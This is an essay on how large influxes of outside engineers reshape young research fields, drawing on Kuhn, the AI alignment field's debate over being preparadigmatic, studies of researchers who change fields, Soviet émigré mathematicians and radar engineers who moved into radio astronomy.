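# How a sudden influx of outside engineers reshapes a preparadigmatic research field

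## What a preparadigmatic field is and what counts as an influx

In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods to trust or what a solution would look like. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In 1958 Kuhn began a year among social scientists and noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom had such arguments, though Kuhn doubted that their answers were any firmer. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which he defined as achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that supply, for a time, its model problems and solutions.

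Young fields have sometimes taken in many technically trained outsiders. Radar engineers moved into astronomy, physicists into early molecular biology, and speech engineers into computational linguistics. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, may be seeing a similar influx. Alignment researchers disagree about whether many more engineers would speed up the work, shift it toward problems engineers can finish, or both.

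### Research before a paradigm

Kuhn's opening example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of light before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of the nature of light was generally accepted. One school thought light was particles that leave material bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third included something given off by the eye itself. Each school emphasized the optical effects its theory explained best, and either adjusted the theory to fit the rest or left them for later. Writers on optics could take nothing for granted, so each book started again from the foundations. They chose their supporting experiments fairly freely, because there was no standard set of effects that every theory had to explain, and they spent much of their argument on rival schools. Kuhn insists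 that these people were scientists, but he doubts that their combined work amounted to science.

Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century looked much the same. Kuhn counts almost as many theories as there were important experimenters, although most of the experimenters read one another's work. Some treated attraction and the charge that comes from rubbing as the basic phenomena, explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Those who started from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through materials, and had trouble explaining why charged bodies attract and repel.

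Kuhn argues that without an agreed theory, every fact that might bear on a subject looks equally relevant. Researchers collect whatever facts are easy to find, including some from crafts such as medicine and metallurgy, and Kuhn thinks this is why technology has often mattered so much at the birth of a science. For example, the catalogues of observations that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled list heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, beside the warmth of dung heaps, which stayed too complicated for theory for a long time. The catalogues also leave out facts that turned out to matter. Almost no early account of electricity mentions that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after flying to it, because observers thought this electrical repulsion was a mechanical effect.

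The Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, broke the deadlock. Several believers in an electrical fluid had tried to bottle it, and at least two investigators independently arrived at the jar in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain how it worked. His success was the best argument for his theory and won over most of the next generation, even though the theory never accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

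### What changes once a paradigm forms

According to Kuhn, electricians after Franklin stopped restating fundamentals to one another. They could spend years on narrow measurements with special equipment because they trusted that the measurements would mean something. The foundations were now covered in textbooks, and researchers stopped writing books for any interested reader and instead wrote short articles that only colleagues could follow. The profession ignored people who kept to the older views. Franklin reports that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to be the last of his school except for one pupil.

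A new paradigm wins because it does better than its rivals on a few problems that researchers already regard as acute. It is still mostly a promise, and it leaves them a great deal of detailed work, which Kuhn calls normal science and compares to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that people doing a crossword expect to have a reasonable chance of finishing it, and expect the result to depend mainly on their own ability. A paradigm lets newcomers to a field expect the same, because a capable graduate can read the textbook, pick a puzzle and know when it is solved. Without a paradigm, the graduate has to decide what the puzzle is and then persuade people with other ideas that the answer counts.

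The main objection to this sequence is that many fields never fit it. Kuhn himself called his division between the two periods "much too schematic". In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he conceded that the early schools also have paradigms. He now thought that a maturing field acquires a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies hard puzzles and ensures that clever researchers can solve them. He also gave up the assumption that a subject such as heat or electricity always has a single research community.

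Historians no longer accept part of Kuhn's best example. According to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), they still think Franklin important but see his ideas as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. Kindi, who has written on Kuhn's reception, finds that historians of science acknowledge his impact but say their discipline changed by moving away from him. Molecular biology doesn't fit Kuhn's scheme well either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the double helix transformed biology without a prior crisis in which an old theory had visibly failed. The social sciences may never settle on a paradigm. Kuhn suspected that some of them could not sustain long stretches of puzzle-solving, partly because the societies they study keep changing and need fresh interpretation. The same worry applies to research on AI models, which developers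 replace every few months. It is therefore safer to use "preparadigmatic" to describe how much a field's members disagree now than to predict that they will come to agree.

### Alignment research, and whether it is preparadigmatic

Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data and then reward some kinds of output over others. The resulting behaviour may match what they wanted only in the situations they thought to test. Alignment research tries to close the gap between intended and actual behaviour, including in systems more capable than people, whose work people may be unable to check. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes alignment as the technical project of getting a system to act reliably on the values of one or more humans. It notes that some researchers pursue this because they fear for human survival, while others have a wider range of dangers and opportunities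 in mind. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used software to group the field's articles by similarity of text and settled on five clusters: AI agents that act in an environment, tools such as language models, conceptual foundations, human values, and governance. Much of this work appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and never reaches a journal.

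Researchers disagree about how far the field has come. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures including compliance with written specifications, but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In the 2010s, many people working on alignment thought humanity might have to solve it on the first attempt. Some researchers now believe most of the work is done, while others flatly reject that view.

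John Wentworth, an independent researcher who wrote a critical postmortem of the field in 2024, has made the best-known case that alignment is preparadigmatic. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on optics and argues that alignment researchers lack both the answers and the right "frames", meaning ways of posing the problem. *The Plan* adds that they do not know which questions are most important. Wentworth advises researchers to write a great deal. Because they share no common frame, they must explain their frames, tools, agenda and strategy to people who hold different ones. Wentworth thinks such discussion spreads ideas and eventually creates a paradigm. Writing also helps newcomers get funding, since those without references usually have to convince grantmakers through work posted online.

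Thomas Kwa, another researcher in the field, replies that this gets Kuhn wrong. He argues that paradigms form when somebody produces a result that impresses rival camps, which shows that at least part of that person's frame was right, rather than when researchers swap frames until everybody holds some average of them. On this view, researchers should talk to one another mainly to learn which problems the other camps consider important, then work on those problems with their own methods. Kwa allows that a frame needs some development before it can solve anything.

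Kuhn's history supports Kwa on the mechanism, since the electricians came to agree because Franklin explained the Leyden jar, not because anyone talked them into it. But members of every school could charge the jar, discharge it and be puzzled by it. Some of the rival views in alignment differ chiefly about systems more capable than any that researchers can yet examine, so a result that impresses one camp may seem irrelevant to another. *Disagreements about alignment* makes the related argument that the field will not necessarily resolve its internal disputes without deliberate work on the assumptions behind each framework. These disputes matter because a system that is aligned only by one framework's standards may not be aligned.

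The dispute looks different in different parts of the field. Wentworth wrote that alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented. That is less true now, because researchers can run experiments on capable models and watch a method fail. In that work, they can reach agreement by Kwa's route. Questions about the behaviour of much more powerful systems are still close to Kuhn's picture of early optics. Kirchner and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, since exploration may keep a field from settling too early. Their five clusters are weak evidence about schools, because the choice of five was partly a judgement and articles can use similar wording even when their authors share no method.

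It can also be argued that Kuhn's account doesn't fit alignment research. He wrote about sciences whose members wanted to understand nature. Alignment researchers want to produce an AI system that is safe to build and use, and they agree more about that goal than about how to reach it. The Apollo programme might be a better comparison than optics. Kuhn himself observed that specialist journals and societies usually appear when a science receives its first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. If alignment is like those fields, it can acquire conferences, courses and thousands of staff while its members still disagree about the foundations.

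### Engineers, influxes and three outcomes

A generalist engineer is a person skilled at building and testing technical systems who has no training in the field they enter. A typical example is a programmer who takes a job in alignment after ten years of keeping a large web service running. An influx is the arrival, within a few years, of a large number of outsiders relative to the size of the existing field. There is no agreed threshold, and the ratio of newcomers to existing members matters more than the number of newcomers. Kuhn guessed that a working scientific specialty typically has about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. Forty arrivals in three years would change such a group a good deal but would have no noticeable effect on physics as a whole. Speed matters because established researchers, or incumbents, can train newcomers in their own habits when only a few arrive at a time.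 When many arrive together, they are more likely to learn from one another.

An influx can affect a field's output, its progress on its central problems, and the variety of its approaches. These often change independently. Bacon's followers produced plenty of output but made little progress. Electricians in the half-century after 1740 added few new kinds of phenomena to their lists, yet by Kuhn's account their subject became a science in that period. Output, meaning papers, software, datasets and tests, is easy to count. Progress is much harder to measure, especially in a preparadigmatic field, whose members disagree about which problems are central, so observers are tempted to count papers instead.

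An influx can reduce a field's variety in shares of effort without reducing it in absolute numbers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of them theorists, and 300 engineers arrive, 10 of whom take up theory. The theorists' share falls from 50% to 15%, even though their number rises from 50 to 60. If 20 theorists then leave because funders prefer the newcomers' projects, the field has narrowed by both measures, and a line of work may be in danger.

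Narrowing can help a field. Kuhn thought that the drastically restricted vision of normal science lets researchers go deep. He also thought that the restriction corrects itself, because a paradigm creates expectations, and researchers widen their search when those expectations keep failing. But in his account the restriction follows an achievement that has already won over the rival schools. A field might also narrow because many of its members prefer problems they know how to finish. It would then have the restricted vision without the earlier success that justified it, and perhaps without any shared expectations whose failure would lead people to look elsewhere.

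### What past cases can and cannot show

The historical record is a biased sample. People write histories of fields that succeeded, so outsiders who entered a young field and left nothing behind are mostly missing. Accounts of the successes are also tidied up. Kuhn compared the image of science in textbooks to the image of a country in a tourist brochure. Large statistical studies of researchers who change fields include the moves that went badly, but they follow individuals and cannot show what would have happened to a whole field without its newcomers.

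It is also hard to separate the effects of the newcomers' skills and habits from other causes. Outsiders tend to arrive along with new funding or a new instrument that makes old questions answerable, and either could produce a burst of results by itself. Kuhn offers little help here, because he admitted to saying almost nothing about technology or about social and economic conditions. A historical case is stronger evidence when a particular person is documented to have brought in a particular technique that incumbents lacked.

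The entrants also differed from the people who might now move into alignment. Many were physicists, a background few biologists shared, with long training in research and a taste for simple general laws. A software engineer may be better at making a complicated system work and less practised at deciding what is worth finding out. Wentworth warns newcomers to alignment that an idea which draws on programming skill and some experience of machine learning has quite possibly occurred to somebody already, since most people in the field have that background.

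## What entry costs newcomers and does to established researchers

Researchers who move into a new subject tend to produce less influential work there than people who stay in their own. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, comparing tens of millions of scientific papers and well over a million US patents. It calls a move away from one's earlier subjects a pivot, and the accompanying loss of impact the pivot penalty. Other researchers have found circumstances in which outsiders do well, and two economists have measured how a sudden arrival of talented foreigners affected the people already in a field.

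### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues infer what a paper is about from the journals it cites. For each author, they count how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and then make the same count for the new paper. Both counts are lists with one number per journal. If p is the past list and n is the new one, then

pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (|p| × |n|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Its numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the products of the two lists' entries. Its denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if both lists cite the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they share no journals, so pivots run from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

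Suppose there are only three journals, A, B and C. An author's recent papers cited A 30 times, B 40 times and C never. The new paper cites B 12 times and C 16 times. Multiplying the two counts for each journal gives 0, 480 and 0, which add up to 480. The two lists of counts have lengths of 50 and 20, which multiply to 1,000. The similarity is therefore 480/1,000, or 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. If the new paper had cited only A three times and B four times, the pivot would have been 0, because the proportions match the old ones. If it had cited only C, the pivot would have been 1. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average their pivots.

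The pivot score measures how far authors have moved from their old literature, which is not quite the same as distance from their old skills. An engineer who applies a familiar technique to an unfamiliar subject, and cites that subject's journals, will get a high score even though most of the work was routine. Hill and colleagues also include only people with at least five papers or five patents. A programmer who has never published anything has no pivot score, so the results for papers apply only indirectly to many of the generalist engineers who might enter a young field.

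### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The hit rate was 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% for those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also earned about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, while those with the largest earned about 55% fewer. When researchers enter a new field, out of 22 broad ones, their pivot size typically rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7, and their chance of a hit drops by roughly 40%.

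Some of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% reflects who pivots. People who stay in one area may be stronger researchers, or have better jobs, than people who move. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with other papers by the same person, the penalty remained but was much smaller. The headline figures are therefore a poor forecast of what any one person would lose by moving.

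They also leave out work that never got published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, which are drafts that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest pivots did. If 2.2% of published large-pivot papers are hits and a third of the drafts are never published, the hit rate per draft is closer to 1.5%.

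To test whether moving causes the loss, Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction makes a line of research less attractive to people building on it, including those who had no plans to leave. The study mainly compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, but had not written it, with a control group who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers made larger pivots and their hit rate fell relative to the controls. This is better evidence of causation than the overall correlation. But it concerns people pushed out of their old work, and some of their loss may come from the wasted effort rather than the move. Someone who changes field by choice, after months of preparation, may do better.

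### What might explain it

Being unknown in a new field doesn't seem to fully explain why newcomers are cited less. Hill and colleagues compared papers that one author published in the same year and the same field, or even in the same journal, so that the author's reputation and the likely readers were about the same. The paper with the larger pivot still tended to do worse. The penalty also appears outside science, where later patents are less likely to cite large-pivot papers and the stock market values large-pivot patents less on the day they are granted.

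Large pivots are rare among the most cited papers. They would be common there if pivoting were a gamble that usually fails but occasionally produces a huge success. Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest, at thresholds from the top 10% of citations to the top 0.1%. Small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to reach a given threshold, and the disadvantage of large pivots was greater at the higher thresholds.

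The papers' content partly explains the penalty. Large-pivot papers often cite combinations of journals that are unusual for science as a whole, not just for the author. But they contain few of the conventional combinations that highly cited papers usually have alongside the unusual ones. In other words, newcomers bring something new but lack the ordinary background knowledge that would make it useful to the field. A substantial penalty remained after Hill and colleagues controlled for both novelty and conventionality, so other factors must also contribute.

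The patent results are probably the most relevant to engineers. Hill and colleagues found that patents further from an inventor's past work did worse in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. Inventors tended to make either very small or very large pivots, which Hill's team thinks may happen because companies assign people to projects. The penalty for pivoting appeared even with an employer choosing the direction and paying for the work.

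None of this can show whether newcomers help a field as a whole. Hits are defined by rank, so 5% of papers would still be hits even if a hundred engineers arrived and doubled everyone's rate of progress. Citation counts also miss software and datasets that people use without citing them, and newcomers' questions that lead established researchers to recheck an assumption. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper complained that it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and also raised concerns about the timing of rewards and the use of journals rather than fields. The complaint about benefits still stands, but Hill and colleagues have reasonable answers to the other two. The penalty looks similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and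 it survives when they replace 40,225 journals with 154 fields.

### Whether a young field is cheaper to enter

There is a good argument that the penalty should be smaller in a preparadigmatic field. Researchers in an old field have to learn a great deal before they can contribute, which Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the pivot study, has called the burden of knowledge. In a young field there is less to learn, so established researchers have less of a head start.

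The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest thing to a large-scale test. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers from 2020 on the disease, which nobody had studied before. Researchers came from all over science and moved far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers that year. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more coauthors than was typical for their fields, and researchers worked unusually often with people they had never published with before.

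Because the papers were too recent to have collected many citations, Hill and colleagues judged them by how often the journals that accepted them had published hit papers. By that standard, researchers who had moved further from their earlier work still did worse, despite the new subject, the emergency and a lot of collaboration. This was true of large and small teams, of teams with and without new members, and of work with and without a grant.

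The results by field are weak evidence that researchers face a smaller penalty for entering a subject when the subject itself is new. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 89.5% of fields for papers on other subjects in 2020, but in only 59.5% of fields for papers on COVID-19. A smaller penalty would produce this pattern, but the difference could also arise with no change in the penalty. Many fields produced few COVID-19 papers, and Hill and colleagues included any field with at least 20. Estimates from such small samples are noisy, and if they were pure noise, about half would be negative. The COVID-19 pivots were also bunched near the top of the scale, which makes a slope harder to detect.

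COVID-19 is also an imperfect model of a field without a paradigm. The virus was new, but virology, epidemiology and intensive care were established fields, and their specialists had large advantages. They also broadly agreed on what it meant for a vaccine to work.

Computer science appears to be another exception. In 10 of 153 fields, larger pivots did not go with lower impact, and the three largest of the 10 were branches of computing. Hill and colleagues suspect an artefact, because computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and databases often treat each year's conference as a separate journal. An author who publishes at the same conference every year may then appear to keep changing subject. The 10 fields contain only 0.18% of all papers, and the bigger branches of computer science show the usual penalty. Still, the measure is least reliable for conference publishing,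 which is the norm in machine learning, so applying its exact numbers to alignment research would be unwise.

Newcomers can also face a penalty before they have any expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants from another discipline do worse in admissions, even though few applicants of any kind have a reputation yet. The study includes suggestive evidence that a recommendation from somebody who publishes in the target discipline removes about three quarters of the disadvantage. This implies that much of the disadvantage comes from admissions committees being unsure about outsiders. It isn't all prejudice, since students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work.

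Engineers entering a preparadigmatic field probably have less to learn but more trouble getting noticed. They save years of study, but may spend some of that time trying to get evaluators' attention. Without agreed tests of success, evaluators have less to go on when a stranger applies, so they may rely more on people they know. This fits Wentworth's advice that newcomers to alignment without references should post their work online.

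### When outsiders do well

Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, give a reason to want outsiders despite the penalty. They argue that new hypotheses often come from conversations between an insider who can tell that a result is surprising and an outsider who knows a pattern that would explain it. Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 illustrates the insider's role. Anyone could have seen the screen glow, but Röntgen knew that shields and magnets ought to stop or deflect cathode rays, so he could see that something was wrong when they didn't. Insiders who can notice such anomalies are still badly placed to resolve them, because they have learned the same theories as everyone else in their field.

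Some experimental evidence supports the outsider's role. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to LLMs*, describe an experiment in which carpenters, roofers and inline skaters proposed improvements to safety equipment for their own activity and for the others. Each group's ideas were more novel for the other activities than for its own. However, Hill and colleagues also found that large pivots, though novel, do badly on average.

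If Duede and Evans are right, outsiders should be most useful where insiders have firm expectations, which preparadigmatic fields lack. The early electricians Kuhn describes, for example, saw nothing anomalous in electrical repulsion. An engineer who joins such a field may bring a useful pattern but find nobody who can say which puzzle it solves.

Biomedical research gives much larger-scale evidence that outsiders can improve a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how publication in a subfield changes after a leading scientist dies. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. An algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts found the articles closest to each scientist's recent papers, which gave 3,076 small subfields. The economists built 31,142 comparison subfields in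 the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, then compared how publication changed in the two sets after the death.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the affected subfields and non-collaborators published more. In the 2015 working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% on average. The additional work came from scientists in other fields, although the economists had expected competitors inside the subfield to take over. It drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of it became highly cited.

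In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a star scientist. The researchers concluded that stars had mostly not kept them out by controlling grants and journals. Most of the entry came after the deaths of especially accomplished scientists. A star's former collaborators could still limit entry, particularly in close-knit subfields that had settled on a narrow set of ideas, or where the collaborators influenced funding and publication.

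These outsiders chose when and where to enter, which is a large part of why their success doesn't contradict the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues average over all moves, including those into crowded fields with confident leaders. Azoulay and colleagues observe moves into subfields where a large obstacle has just disappeared, and they stressed in 2015 that outsiders enter only where conditions are less hostile to foreign ideas. The people they could identify were also faculty at US medical schools or holders of federal health grants. A cell biologist who moves into a neighbouring area of cell biology keeps most of their methods, tests and background. The whole domain had a settled framework, so the study shows that established fields can suppress useful outsiders. It is less clear that a preparadigmatic field has anyone dominant enough to suppress them.

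### When the field moves instead

Established researchers can also become partial outsiders if the field changes around them. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. From 2013 onwards, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced much of the work these researchers had been doing. Bao and colleagues measured each researcher's persistence, meaning how similar the text of their new papers was to that of their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured impact as a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

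After 2013, a researcher who was ten points more persistent than another with the same collaborators and past performance ranked 1.77 percentile points lower on impact but published about 0.28 more papers a year. People who changed direction were therefore cited somewhat more but published noticeably less. The effect on impact was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew until the data end in 2022, so a researcher who retrained in 2013 would have seen little of the benefit within a normal grant.

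The loss of output is better established than the gain in impact. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in that sample, although the matched test is less sensitive than the main one. Persistent researchers still score higher when impact is multiplied by the number of papers. Many of the original group had also stopped publishing at these conferences, and the number who published there each year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Bao and colleagues find that those who left were mostly less productive, less cited and more junior, and that the result holds if they are assumed to have kept their earlier level of impact. That assumption may overstate the impact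 of anyone who tried the new methods and failed.

Hill and colleagues found that researchers who move usually lose by it, but these researchers gained, most likely because they were moving in the same direction as the people who judged their work. The popularity of topics explains about a fifth of the disadvantage of persistence, and Bao and colleagues cannot cleanly separate the rest into better research and reviewers' changing tastes. Either way, pivoting toward what a field is coming to value carries different odds from pivoting in general. In a preparadigmatic field, nobody knows what the field will come to value, and a large enough influx might help to decide it.

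The most productive researchers and the longest-standing teams adapted least. Bao and colleagues point out that productive researchers have the most to lose by retraining, so their failure to adapt need not be stubbornness. Incumbents who do not adapt can lose influence while keeping their jobs and publishing as much as ever.

### What happens to incumbents

Established researchers can also lose more directly, when newcomers compete with them for jobs and journal space. The best evidence is Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). From 1922 until the Soviet Union fell, its mathematicians worked largely apart from the West. The authorities opened their letters abroad and required special permission for foreign publication, and at times violators risked prison. When these restrictions ended, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians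 emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary with the same title (2012).

The long isolation made it possible to estimate what would have happened without them. Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different things, partly because of where a few brilliant people happened to work and whom they taught. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. So Americans who worked on integral equations suddenly had many new colleagues with similar expertise, while American statisticians had hardly any. Almost nobody had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their specialities with this competition in mind. Borjas and Doran used records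 of every mathematics paper from the previous 70 years to compare Americans whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet research to those whose work did not, before and after 1992.

As a group, the Americans whose work overlapped most with that of the émigrés produced far less than their earlier careers would have predicted. The best of them were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weakest were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The émigrés' publications in the United States roughly made up for the shortfall, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

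The results for students are similar. The émigrés' students had more productive careers than other students at the same institutions, so the Soviet mathematicians clearly had something to teach. But students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

Established researchers can learn from newcomers and still publish less, because ideas can spread freely while jobs and journal pages stay fixed. American mathematicians said at the time that they were learning a great deal, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that the visits had been "fantastic". Suppose that the journals in a speciality publish 200 papers a year and receive 400 submissions of similar quality. An incumbent who submits two papers can expect to publish one. If newcomers add 100 submissions and the journals add no pages, the acceptance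 rate falls from 50% to 40%, and the same incumbent can expect to publish 0.8 papers. Newcomers now publish 40 papers, and incumbents publish 160 instead of 200. The published papers may be better on average if the newcomers are good, but counting papers doesn't measure that improvement.

Competition for faculty posts works the same way, but its effects last longer. If a speciality has 20 openings and émigrés fill six, six other people take jobs at less research-focused institutions or leave. They then have less time for research, so they publish less in later years too, even if journals expand.

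Borjas and Doran separated competition for jobs from competition for journal space by looking at other countries. In countries that received few émigrés, mathematicians faced little new competition for jobs, but they still had to compete for space in international journals once Soviet mathematicians could publish abroad. If only jobs mattered, mathematicians in those countries should have lost nothing, and if only journals mattered, losses should not have depended on how many émigrés a country received. The pattern across countries suggests that both mattered.

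The Soviet arrivals were accomplished mathematicians who could do the same work as the Americans they displaced. A generalist engineer entering a young field may instead do work that incumbents need and can't do themselves, such as building the software for an experiment. For incumbents whose skills the newcomers lack, a better comparison is the American theorists whose work overlapped little with the Soviets'. Funders may also add posts to a young field as people arrive, and a field that publishes much of its work online has no fixed number of pages. But Borjas and Doran also name the audience's attention as a limit, and that one is harder to lift. If 300 engineers join 100 researchers and everybody writes at the same rate, each incumbent has four times as much to read and no more time to read it.

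## New instruments brought by radar engineers to astronomy

The radar researchers who took up astronomy after the Second World War faced far less competition than the Soviet mathematicians, who competed with Americans for the same posts and journal pages, because they studied radio waves from space, which almost no astronomer had the equipment to receive. The leading groups were at Sydney, Cambridge and Jodrell Bank, a field station of the University of Manchester. Most of the sources in one of their early catalogues did not exist, but within twenty-five years of the war radio astronomers had discovered radio galaxies, quasars and pulsars.

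### Jansky and Reber before the war

Karl Jansky, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, was studying static on shortwave radio links when he noticed a faint hiss whose daily cycle matched the movement of the stars. In 1933 he announced that it came from the Milky Way, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. Kellermann and Sheets' *Serendipitous Discoveries in Radio Astronomy*, the proceedings of a 1983 workshop, says that plenty of people were interested but nobody knew what to do next, whereas popular accounts say that astronomers ignored him.

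At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two researchers reproduced Jansky's result and planned a large rotating antenna. The timber, carpentry and iron track would have cost about $2,000, which the physicist Robert Millikan refused as too expensive. At Harvard, Fred Whipple and Jesse Greenstein tried to explain the hiss as heat from dust near the centre of the Galaxy. They could not get the dust above about 30 kelvin, while Jansky's measurements seemed to require a few hundred thousand. The right explanation, fast electrons spiralling in magnetic fields, was not generally accepted in the West until 1956, according to *Cosmic Noise*, Sullivan's (2009) history of the field up to 1953.

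Grote Reber, a radio engineer, read Jansky's papers and in 1937 built a dish about 9.5 metres across in his backyard in Illinois, at his own expense. The *Astrophysical Journal* eventually published his maps of the radio sky, but its editors made him leave out his theory, which several astronomers thought was wrong. Reber reported his measurements in engineers' units. He later told Kellermann that he knew how to convert them into temperatures but expected astronomers to reject such absurdly high figures. In a review of *Cosmic Noise*, Cohen (2010) concludes that Jansky and Reber had little influence on what happened after the war.

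### Who the newcomers were

Radar work revived radio astronomy. In February 1942 the British Army asked J. S. Hey, a physicist who had taken a six-week radar course, to investigate what looked like German jamming of anti-aircraft radars. Hey noticed that the interference occurred only in daytime and that the affected antennas were all pointing at the Sun. After the war he mapped the sky with a modified gun-laying radar and found a small, fluctuating radio source in the constellation Cygnus, now called Cygnus A.

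David Edge, a radio astronomer who became a sociologist, compared the groups that followed up these clues in *Styles of research in three radio astronomy groups* (1984). The groups' members had all worked on wartime radar, many of them together. They adapted the same equipment, knew the same antenna theory, and understood at least some Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a signal into regular waves. Edge's earlier book with Michael Mulkay, *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), covers how radio astronomy emerged in Britain.

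The Sydney group belonged to the Radiophysics Laboratory, a government radar laboratory that kept its staff together when the war ended. Joseph Pawsey, who led the group, had a Cambridge doctorate. None of the leading researchers had any background in astronomy, and most of the scientists and engineers apart from Pawsey had no postgraduate degree, according to Ken Kellermann's foreword to Orchiston, Robertson and Sullivan's *Golden Years of Australian Radio Astronomy* (2021). The group worked in twos and threes at field stations around the city.

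Martin Ryle went straight into radar research after graduating in 1939. At Cambridge, his superior, J. A. Ratcliffe, wanted to resume studying the upper atmosphere but let Ryle work on radio waves from space instead. Ryle had hardly any money. According to Cavendish Astrophysics' *A Brief History of Radio Astronomy in Cambridge*, his group took five truckloads of surplus equipment from a military research establishment, including captured German radar dishes 3 and 7.5 metres across. The instrument for their first sky survey cost about £350.

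Bernard Lovell had studied cosmic rays, fast particles from space, at Manchester before the war. He borrowed three army trailers holding a radar transmitter, a receiver and a diesel generator, and set them up in a university quadrangle, where interference from electric trams swamped the signal. In December 1945 a botanist offered him a field at Jodrell Bank for two weeks, but he stayed there permanently.

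The newcomers learned astronomy after entering the field. John Bolton read old volumes of astronomical journals at night while his Sydney receivers ran. Bernard Mills, also of Sydney, spent a year at Caltech to learn the basics. Kellermann thinks their ignorance seldom got in the way of discovery, but he gives one example where it did. Bolton and two colleagues matched radio sources to M87 and NGC 5128, then argued that both objects lay inside our own Galaxy, because anything further away would have to be extraordinarily powerful. Both are in fact separate galaxies, and their radio emission is that powerful.

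### How small antennas can do the work of a large one

A telescope cannot separate objects closer together than an angle of roughly λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength and D is the telescope's width (one radian is about 57 degrees). These groups worked mostly with waves more than a metre long, millions of times longer than light waves. At a wavelength of 1.7 metres, a 7.5-metre dish blurs together everything within about 13 degrees, which is about 26 times the Sun's apparent width of half a degree.

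An interferometer avoids the problem by combining signals from two antennas some distance apart. A wave from a source off to one side reaches one antenna first and travels slightly further to the other. The two signals reinforce each other when the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths and cancel when it is half a wavelength more. As the Earth turns, the extra distance changes, so the combined signal swings between strong and weak in a pattern of fringes. When the source is high in the sky, the signal goes from one peak to the next each time the source moves through an angle of about λ/d radians, where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance between the antennas. With antennas 300 metres apart and the same 1.7-metre waves, that angle is about a third of a degree.

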